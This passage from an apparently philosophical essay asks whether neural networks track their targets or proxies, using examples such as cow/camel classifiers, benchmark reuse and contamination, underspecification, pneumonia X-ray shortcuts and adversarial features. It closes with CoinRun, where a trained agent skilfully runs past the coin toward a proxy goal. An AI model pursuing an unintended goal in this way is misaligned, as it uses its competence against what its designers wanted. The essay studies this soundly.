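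Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel reply that both problems disappear if the model is *about* its target, and that a model can be about something without a user's intentions. Brains contain states that are about things without anyone interpreting them, and the main naturalistic theories of how this is possible, including teleosemantics, could apply to networks. They think AlphaFold 2 represents the shapes of proteins, because its interactions with its environment would otherwise be mysterious. But classical teleosemantics fits badly with their claim that AlphaFold 2 would represent its target even without a history.

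Florian Boge takes the opposite view, that talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor without a human interpreter. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, raises similar doubts about generic networks, standard designs that scientists apply with little theory of the problem. A scientific model is supposed to let people learn about the world by reasoning about the model. Some accounts say this requires a mapping from parts of the model to parts of the target. Scientists who use a generic network make no such mapping, since they just enter the data and read off the answer. Other accounts require only that scientists can justify their inferences, but one prominent version still requires an interpretation of the model's elements. Without that condition, any inference from one thing to another might count as representation.

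Kieval makes an exception for networks whose design reflects a theory of the target. AlphaFold 2's design makes its estimated distances satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Kieval argues that such constraints give scientists some reason to think the network's internal states track real structure, even if nobody can interpret those states. This reason is modest, because distances among any three points satisfy the inequality, so the rule excludes impossible shapes without favouring the right shape over other possible ones.

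In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation". If the word means an internal state with a function, networks obviously have representations. If it means a relation between the network and its target, they still qualify, because their inputs and outputs stand for features of the target. But Duede sees no good reason to think that the units and connections in between stand for particular features. He compares networks to highly idealised models, such as one that treats a fluid as points moving on a grid. Such a model can reproduce large-scale flow, but anyone who thought the grid depicted a real fluid would draw false conclusions.

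In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also compares networks to idealised models, but argues that representation doesn't require similarity. A photograph with its colours inverted looks less like its subject than the original does, yet it supports the same conclusions once we know how to convert it. Similarly, a network might represent melanoma, a skin cancer, if we had a key for translating facts about the network into true claims about moles. Sullivan counts reliance on reliable proxies as one possible idealisation in a trained network. With a suitable key, even B could then represent its target, because it supports the true conclusion that a photograph with a green background probably shows a cow. That conclusion might help someone studying photographers' habits, but it won't help an agency that has to classify pictures from the beach.

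Of these accounts, Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is the closest to the idea of tracking. On this account, a system understands a property of its target if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target through stable links and supports reliable prediction. A regularity is real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions clearly better than chance.

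By that definition, the link between grass and cows in the agency's collection is real. Listing the labels of 10,000 photographs takes 10,000 bits. Someone who can see the backgrounds needs only the rule "cow if green, otherwise camel" and a list of the 500 exceptions, which takes about 2,900 bits. Only Freeborn's requirement that links be *stable* can therefore exclude B, and whether a link is stable depends on where people will use the network. Freeborn also expects understanding to come in degrees and to be "fractured", meaning that competence is spread over fragments that each work in a limited region. Classifier C, with its separate rules for clear and blurred pictures, is a simple example.

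Much of the disagreement comes from different purposes. Kieval wants to know whether scientists can learn about the world by reasoning from a network, and accepts that experiments may show that the network uses information about interpretable features. A pathologist who only needs correct verdicts could accept Kieval's argument and still trust a network that tracks metastases.

### Representation without aboutness

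Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel have since moved to a weaker claim. In a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom raised two doubts about the earlier argument and introduced quasi-representation in response. In *Explaining AI's successes*, he and Curtis-Trudel apply the notion to GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather. A state in GraphCast would be a quasi-representation if it played the role that a representation of air pressure would play, even if nothing made it *about* air pressure. A defender can make this claim without choosing a theory of aboutness, and anti-realists can accept it too. Because the claim is weaker, the argument from predictive success can support it more easily.

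Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend the notion of a quasi-representation, something that would be a representation if it were about something, against the charges that it is underspecified and trivial. The triviality charge arises because almost anything can be made to represent something else, as when a general at dinner makes a salt cellar stand for a tank just by saying so. If everything would be a representation once it was about something, then everything is a quasi-representation, and we learn nothing from finding one in a network.

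The notion can escape this charge if a representation needs more than aboutness. Suppose the state must also carry information about a particular feature, and the system must use it. The salt cellar fails because it doesn't move when the tank moves, and a network state fails if it has no influence on the output. The notion is then substantial, but only once someone has specified the feature and the further conditions. Even then, B's green state qualifies as a quasi-representation of the background, and on the agency's test it meets the same conditions for the animal. The notion therefore removes the question of aboutness without settling whether a system tracks the target or a proxy.

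### A working criterion

The useful standard for judging a given system is the definition of tracking used for the two classifiers. A state must follow the target even when proxies diverge from it, and must affect the outputs. Correlation on the original test is not enough to meet this standard, but no particular history or theory of aboutness is required. To apply it, the judge has to name the target, the proxies and the range of inputs that matter.

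We can define tracking the target more exactly by imagining two separate changes to each photograph: replacing a camel with a cow without changing the background, and replacing sand with grass without changing the animal. The table shows how much each change raises the share of photographs that each classifier labels "cow". As before, one photograph in ten is blurred, and on those A guesses while C uses the grass.

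| Classifier | Camel replaced by cow, same background | Sand replaced by grass, same animal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 points | 0 points |
| B | 0 points | 100 points |
| C | 90 points | 10 points |

A and C track the animal equally well, but C also relies on a proxy in a tenth of the pictures. B doesn't track the animal at all. These figures measure answers, so we can't tell from them which internal state is responsible. But if replacing the animal never changes B's answers, no state that those answers depend on could track the animal.

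Requiring only correlation, or only that Harding's criteria be met on the original test, would admit both A and B and reveal little that the score hadn't already shown. Requiring structural correspondence would make sense for AlphaFold 2, where a user may need the whole shape to be right, but it could exclude a simple classifier that works. Requiring content fixed by function would exclude an untrained duplicate of A and might admit B. Kieval's standard would exclude many networks that track their targets, which is reasonable for learning how metastases develop but not for merely finding them.

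## Working out what selection and gradient descent explain by themselves

Classifier B scores 95% on the agency's test without tracking cows, so at least one real success doesn't require tracking the target. A selectionist would go further and claim that training, testing and discarding are enough to explain why the agency's networks do well and will continue to do well, whatever is inside them. Part of that claim can be proved, but the proof assumes that some of the candidates are good, and explaining where good candidates come from is harder.

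### Trusting a winning score without looking inside

Take a single network whose parameters the agency fixed before scoring it. Its true error is the share of photographs it would get wrong in an endless supply from the same source. A test on $n$ photographs only estimates that share. If the photographs are independent of one another, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the estimate can be badly off:

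$$P(|\text{test error} - \text{true error}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 photographs, the chance that the test is off by more than two percentage points is below 0.0007.

Now suppose the agency has $N$ networks, all fixed before the test. The chance that at least one of their scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most $2Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that sum equal to $d$, the risk of error the agency will accept, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

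$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/d)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 networks, 10,000 photographs and $d = 0.05$, the margin is 2.3 points. So with 95% probability, every network's true error is within 2.3 points of its test error. Because the margin holds for all the networks at once, it applies to the winner even though the agency chose that network for its score. If the winner scores 95%, its accuracy on further photographs from the same source is almost certainly above 92%.

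The margin grows slowly with the number of candidate networks, $N$, because $N$ appears inside a logarithm. It is 1.4 points for one network and 3.0 for a million. These margins are worst cases. If the chance errors in the test scores of a thousand equally good networks were independent, the highest score would exceed that network's true accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

The derivation doesn't refer to parameters, layers or internal states, so it would also hold for a thousand trained pigeons. This is the best case for selectionism, and it answers much of Lipton and Psillos's objection that countless theories fit the same past results. Countless rules fit the agency's test, but the agency had only a thousand candidates, and it fixed them before seeing the test. It is very unlikely that any bad rule among those thousand would do well on 10,000 photographs by luck.

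The guarantee assumes that new photographs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test photographs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. It is standard in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when performance on a sample carries over to new cases. When B's score drops to 50% in the new place, the theorem is still true, but its assumption no longer holds. Selection therefore gives reason to expect both A and B to keep succeeding, but only while new photographs come from that distribution.

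### Using one test many times

The derivation also requires the agency to fix its candidates before the test. In practice, developers score a network, adjust the design and score the next one on the same photographs. Each new candidate then depends on earlier scores, and therefore on the test.

A contestant who knows nothing about animals can exploit this by submitting 1,000 sets of answers to the 10,000 photographs, each chosen by coin tosses. Each set typically scores about half a point above or below 50%. The contestant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 1,000 score slightly above it, and then answers each photograph by majority vote. This entry scores about 60% on the test, but the same method would be right only half the time on new photographs. The test score is therefore off by ten points, whereas the margin for 1,001 networks fixed in advance would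 be 2.3 points.

The formula still covers this case if $N$ counts every entry the contestant might have ended up with. There were $2^{1000}$ possible patterns of "above" and "below", each leading to a different combined entry, so $N = 2^{1000}$ and the margin is 18.7 points. So a test can become much less reliable after a thousand uses, even if nobody sees its labels.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), which places a program between the developer and the held-out data. The program compares each candidate's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with a little random noise added. Otherwise it reports only the training score. The coin-tossing contestant would learn nothing useful, because sets of random answers score close to 50% on both, but a developer whose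 network has overfitted would still find out. Each report of a real difference releases some information about the held-out data, so these reports must be limited, but the program can safely score a great many other candidates.

Few public tests have this protection, yet their scores have been more reliable than the contestant's trick would suggest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Contestants can score their entries repeatedly on one set of data, while a separate set, used once, decides the final ranking. The researchers found that the two sets of scores usually agreed well, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

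Benjamin Recht and colleagues ran a harder check in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers had compared image classifiers on the same part of it for years. The team built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the classifiers kept nearly the same order, and each one-point gain on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. This suggests that years of reuse did not cause the drop, because if researchers had been fitting their networks to the old test photographs, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

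Recht and colleagues suspected that their new photographs were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop in accuracy to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. After correcting for it, they estimated that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points remained unexplained. Moritz Hardt, who worked on the reusable holdout, concludes more generally in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a benchmark's rankings are more dependable than its scores.

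This is useful to anyone choosing between networks, but it is little evidence of whether those networks track the target. A new test set built by the same procedure would still show most cows on grass, so B would keep its rank for the same reason it earned it.

Contamination, where test items or their answers get into the training data, is a worse problem than reuse. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a proposed solution passes. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (2026), OpenAI found in an audit released in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

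That is about 82 problems out of 500. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the published one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most about 84%. A model that had memorised the published solutions could score higher, so selection on such a test would favour memorisation over skill. The 2.3-point margin would not guard against this, because it assumes that the candidates were fixed independently of the test items.

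### What selection could get from a blind pool

With a fresh, uncontaminated test, an agency can trust its winner's score. But the formula gives no reason to expect that score to be high. If all thousand candidates are useless, the formula guarantees only that the test will show this.

To see how much the choosing itself contributes, imagine a pool of candidates that answer by tossing coins. The best of a thousand such candidates will score about 51.6% on 10,000 photographs, and the best of a million about 52.4%. The chance that a given one gets at least 90% right follows from the Chernoff bound, a sharper relative of Hoeffding's inequality:

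$$P(\text{at least } 90\%) \le e^{-n(0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2)} \approx e^{-3681} \approx 10^{-1598}$$

An agency would need roughly $10^{1598}$ coin-tossers to have a reasonable hope of finding one, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

Real candidates are much better than that before any selection. Suppose the agency trains twenty networks whose true accuracies average 94%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Keeping the best scorer raises the expected accuracy by a little under one point. So selection on test performance adds only about one of the roughly 45 points between guessing and the winner, and the average candidate already had the other 44.

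As a selectionist can point out, selection's share is larger than one point, because that figure counts only the last round. For decades, researchers have kept the network designs that scored well and abandoned the rest, so selection has also shaped the designs the agency starts from. But Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, notes that today's networks begin with virtually no information about their tasks and can do nothing useful until training has set their parameters. Everything specific to cows and camels therefore has to come from the training photographs, through gradient descent working on a particular design.

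### Fitting labels that have no pattern

Gradient descent lowers the average penalty on the training data, but this alone doesn't explain why learned systems succeed. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks, and replaced the training labels with random ones, changing nothing else about the training. One frog might now be labelled a ship and the next a truck.

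The networks fitted the random labels anyway. The results below are for two designs of similar size, trained without the usual extra guards against overfitting. They are Inception, which is a convolutional network, and a fully connected network of the same plain kind that learned location from the drawings of stars and moons.

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
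| Inception, 1.65 million parameters | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception, 1.65 million parameters | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, 1.74 million parameters | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 1.74 million parameters | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Gradient descent was equally successful at lowering the training penalty in all four cases, but accuracy on new photographs ranged from chance level to 86%. A low training penalty therefore explains only why a network fits its training data.

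Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random pixels, and the networks fitted those too. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million photographs with random labels from a thousand categories. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test accuracy declined steadily as the random share grew. A single network captured what was left of the real pattern and memorised the random labels.

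The result was hard to explain with statistical learning theory, which had traditionally attributed success on new data to choosing from a limited set of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. The margin formula shows the difficulty when it is applied to Inception's score on its own training data. Training uses those photographs to set the parameters, so $N$ has to count every network the design could have become. If each of the 1.65 million parameters takes up 32 bits, there are about $2^{53{,}000{,}000}$ of them. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, the margin comes to about 1,900 percentage points. A held-out test doesn't have this problem because it scores a network that is already fixed. It can show that Inception generalises (that is, does nearly as well on new data as on its training data), but it can't explain why.

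With true labels, both networks in the table fit the training data perfectly and have about the same number of parameters, yet the convolutional one does 33 points better on new photographs. The usual methods of preventing overfitting make far less difference. Training Inception on randomly cropped copies of the photographs and penalising large parameters raised its test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. So among the many functions that fit the training data, some designs lead to much better ones than others do, because of their inductive bias.

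Networks can learn about their inputs even when the labels are random. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks learned random labels for one set of photographs and then trained on fresh photographs. The earlier training sometimes helped, because the networks had picked up properties of the photographs, and sometimes hurt, because their later layers had become too specialised. The random labels gave the networks no target to track, so organised internal structure can develop without one. Finding such structure is therefore not enough to show that a network tracks its target.

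### Drawing networks at random

Researchers disagree about whether this bias comes from the network's design or from gradient descent. A direct way to separate the two is to fit networks without gradient descent, which Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did in several ways in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The crudest method, guess-and-check, redraws all the parameters at random until the network gets every training example right.

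Guess-and-check selects from a pool of networks drawn blindly, so it is only feasible for tiny training sets. The slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* show it on sixteen handwritten digits from two classes. Someone who labelled these digits by tossing a coin would have one chance in 65,536 of getting all sixteen right, and even then would be right only half the time on new digits. But Chiang and colleagues report that on small training sets their gradient-free methods achieved test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. Drawing parameters at random differs from drawing answers at random because a network's design makes some functions far more likely than others before it has seen any data.

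Guess-and-check was no longer practical on larger sets of 100 to 1,000 examples, so the experimenters used methods that try changes and keep the ones that help. The results suggest that gradients aren't essential. They are weaker evidence about drawing networks at random, because these methods, like gradient descent, improve a network step by step.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made a finer comparison. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method, which computes each step from a small random batch of the training data.) They treated two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on every item in a test set. For each task they trained between ten thousand and a million networks from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often each would appear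 if they drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data perfectly.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely across several network designs and variants of gradient descent. When networks were drawn at random, functions that all fitted the training data differed in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the probable ones tended to be simple and to make few errors on the test. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the way parameters map to functions, with gradient descent adding smaller effects. Because nobody can draw enough random networks to fit a realistic training set, they estimated the second set of frequencies indirectly, using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The tasks were also small, with two possible answers each.

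The idea behind these experiments, known as the volume hypothesis, is that among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. With enough data, this can hold even if the good settings are a tiny share of all settings. Call a setting bad if its true error is above 5%. A bad setting gets all $n$ training examples right with probability at most $0.95^n$, which is less than $e^{-0.05n}$. Suppose that a share $p$ of all settings fit the data and are good. After about 46,000 examples, the good settings will outnumber the bad ones that still fit by about twenty to one, even if $p$ is as small as $10^{-1000}$.

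Selection among all possible settings could therefore produce reliable networks even if good ones were extremely rare. An agency could never make this selection in practice, because finding one survivor might take $10^{1000}$ draws. Gradient descent solves that problem by improving a network gradually, as the clicking dials let a thief open the lock. The network's design still has to make $p$ large enough. For rules that assign an answer to every possible photograph by coin toss, $p$ is so much smaller that no realistic amount of data would be enough.

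Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that $p$ can be large enough for an important class of networks, provided that a small network could do the same job. Suppose a large network contains this small network, and its extra units are switched off so that they always output zero. The connections leading out of those units can then have any strength without affecting the answer. Each of these free connections multiplies the number of settings that compute the same function, so one small solution has an enormous number of near-copies among the large network's settings. Bad settings don't have this advantage, and most of them fail on some training example.

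If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$ and the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, a randomly drawn network that fits $n$ examples has an error of at most roughly $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep inside one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, $wdWD$ is 300,000, so the bound is informative only with well over 300,000 examples. By comparison, the large network has about nine million parameters. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic, since no one can draw networks this way. They chose it to isolate the contribution of the design.

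Others give gradient descent a larger role. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a widespread belief that gradient-based training itself tends to find solutions that generalise, but says the theory is still limited. The clearest case is a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that when many settings of the weights fit the data, gradient descent ends at one with small weights. The model's design can't explain this, because each function has exactly one setting of the weights, so no function takes up more of the parameter space than another. A commenter on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes a similar objection, in a discussion where the parties disagree about whether simple behaviour fills more of the parameter space or gradient descent favours functions with small norms.

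The experiments have not settled the matter. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe the recent results as seemingly contradictory. In one set of experiments, networks found by drawing random parameters until the training error reached zero generalised poorly, while work using methods from molecular dynamics appeared to show the opposite. It seems safe to say that the network's design explains much of the success on small problems. How much it explains in the largest networks is unknown.

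Both accounts explain, without reference to the target, why training arrives at one well-fitting function rather than another. They appeal to how many parameter settings produce a function, or to the size of its weights. For someone judging a particular network, this similarity matters more than the division.

### Whether the bias favours the target

Many researchers describe the bias as a preference for simple functions, a form of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. If targets were generally simpler than their proxies, this preference would be an excellent reason to expect tracking. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the appeal to simplicity is incomplete even without considering proxies.

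Their argument depends on whether simplicity is a property of a *set* of functions or of an *individual* function. In classical theory, a method provably generalises reliably if it chooses from a set that is limited in what it can fit, however complicated each function in the set may be. In the newer accounts, individual functions count as simple because they are smooth, have small weights or have a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects any of these properties to success on new data. This kind of simplicity also depends on the language of description. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ seem simple because they have only one adjustable number, but by choosing $\alpha$ one can split arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way.

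Madhow and Wang connect a small solution to success on new data, but only by assuming that a small solution exists. This leaves unexplained why the regularities in real data are simple in the sense that suits neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers. The world might be simple, though that is a very strong claim. People might make their data simple by the way they collect and classify it. Or the match between data and networks might be local, and here they cite Batterman and Woodward's argument that photographs of the real world have particular statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to find.

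All three answers would explain why networks succeed on data from the same source, but not why a network should track the animal and ignore the grass. The second also gives some reason for concern, because the habits of people who collect data often create simple proxies, as when photographers take pictures of cows on grass.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues tested what happens when a simple feature and a complex one both reveal the label. In one experiment, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could use either half to classify the picture. After training, they shuffled one half at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to about chance, but shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference. The networks had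 learned to use only the digits, although similar networks can learn to tell cars from trucks.

Whether this bias helps depends on which half is the target. If the experimenters had wanted a digit reader, the network would have tracked its target perfectly. The bias favours whichever useful feature is easiest for that kind of network to pick up. In telling cows from camels, that is more likely to be a patch of green than the outline of an animal that may face either way, lie down or stand behind a fence.

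Exceptions to the proxy should favour learning the target, and description length gives a rough estimate of how strongly. A network that relies on grass must memorise the 5% of training photographs where grass misleads, and a list of those exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per training photograph. Suppose a perfect cow detector takes 50,000 bits more to describe than a detector for green. With 10,000 photographs, the grass rule and its list of exceptions are together much shorter than the cow detector. The cow detector becomes shorter only after about 175,000 photographs. If grass had predicted cows perfectly, there would be no exceptions to list, and more data from the same source would never make the cow detector the simpler choice.

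Actual training doesn't always follow this calculation. Shah and colleagues found that networks sometimes relied on the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicted the labels better, which lowered accuracy on the ordinary test too. Combining several independently trained networks could fail to fix this. Such a bias limits what selection can do. If it makes every candidate rely on grass, the agency can train a thousand of them, use a fresh test of any size, and still have only versions of B to choose from.

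## Finding proxies that would pass the same test

Grass was an easy proxy to suspect because the agency's photographs show where the cows are standing. Proxies are harder to spot in most real systems. A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might rely on the lungs, the make of the scanner or a metal marker in the corner of the image, and we may not be able to tell which from its test score.

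Someone judging the network therefore needs a list of features that would have earned about the same score. A good place to start is how people gathered the examples, since this often ties the label to something irrelevant. It also helps to remove part of the input that the task should require and see how much the score drops. The scoring needs checking too, because it may reward something other than the target, such as agreement with an expert who is sometimes wrong.

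### Copies that differ only in their random seed

Such a list matters more because training doesn't reliably find the target, even when the target fits the data as well as its rivals. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it produces can then depend on choices that nobody thought important.

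Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. At the start, each infected person passes the disease to $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day. Case counts from the first weeks reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The table shows two diseases with the same early growth. In this model the share of the population infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$, where $R = \beta D$.

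| | $\beta$ | $D$ | Early growth per day | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 1.2 | 1 day | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Disease 2 | 0.25 | 20 days | 0.2 | 48% |

A forecaster who fits only the early counts can't tell a minor outbreak from one that makes half the population sick at the same time. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$.

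The same thing happens in large networks. The researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated one.

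The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures. ObjectNet's photographs show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies gave different answers to 51% of them, compared with 24.5% of ordinary test pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the copies were right on only about a quarter of ObjectNet, and two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

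D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. They also trained a hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their choices and the real proportion of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

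A system can also end up with a proxy because the best possible score on the original data requires one, which D'Amour and colleagues contrast with underspecification. Their example is a network for detecting skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. The surgeons may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored lower. In the agency's case, A and B illustrate underspecification because they tie, while C beats A by using the grass. The agency could choose A over B without lowering its test score, but choosing A over C would lose 4.5 points.

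Training a few copies of a network with different seeds is an easy way to look for proxies, since the copies disagree on inputs where the training data didn't settle the answer. Agreement is less informative. The networks that learned to read digits and ignore vehicles all relied on the same half of the picture, so comparing them would not have revealed the proxy.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

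*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

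Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random picture with pneumonia than to a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH one. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' pictures with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. In about 73% of pairs, the picture with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH, so the rule orders them correctly. In another 25%, both pictures come from the same hospital, and the rule orders them correctly half the time by guessing. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

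A network trained on pictures from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new pictures from the same two. When it was tested on one hospital at a time, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help it rank the patients, it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures and 0.733 on the NIH ones. It scored 0.815 on pictures from Indiana.

The network could have recognised which hospital a picture came from, since a similar network trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the pictures from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

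To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. A network trained with a rate of 5% at both hospitals scored 0.739 on new pictures from them and 0.732 in Indiana. A second network, trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, scored 0.899 on the hospitals' own pictures and 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who selected on the internal test would have chosen the second network. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the internal gain clearly came from the imbalance.

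During the pandemic, many developers created a more extreme version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe data sets in which every X-ray with COVID-19 came from one source and every X-ray without it came from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The researchers rebuilt one such data set from 408 positive X-rays, mostly from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

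DeGrave and colleagues also tested the left-right markers directly by swapping them between positive and negative pictures. This changed the networks' answers more than swapping random patches of the same size did. But they warn that a good result at a new hospital wouldn't show that a network doesn't rely on proxies, since some proxies also work at other hospitals. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that recognises the patient's sex will have an advantage in both.

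Researchers can check a data set for proxies before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with small models that each respond to a single property, such as the sharpness of the image. If one of these models can separate the positive images from the negative ones, its property is a possible proxy. The method found usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method only finds properties that someone thought to test.

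### Features that people can't see

Even someone who examined the images carefully would miss some proxies. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice, but the change alters a network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these examples come from patterns that predict the label across a standard data set, but that people can't perceive and tiny changes can reverse. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples simply as malfunctions.

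Their evidence included a training set of altered photographs. For each photograph, they chose a new label at random and changed the image imperceptibly until a network assigned it that label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Nothing a person could see in the pictures helped predict the labels, yet networks trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The imperceptible patterns must therefore also help distinguish real cats from real dogs.

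Later work has disputed how to describe these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small fragments of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. The network would then be using part of the target in a fragile way, which is better than using an accident of the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that the patterns are as useful as natural features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes another group of adversarial images, which exploit a blind spot in one network's parameters rather than a pattern in the data.

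If a pathologist looks at a thousand slides and finds no suspicious difference between the healthy and the diseased ones, this excludes only the proxies pathologists can see.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that takes actions, by making actions that led to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The agents received a reward only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

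The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers intended. Such an agent can do more harm than one that gets stuck, because it uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

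This failure is easy to miss in the raw score because the coin often lies on the way to the end, so an agent that ignores it will still collect it quite often. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the ordinary agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small gap may exist only because the ordinary agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

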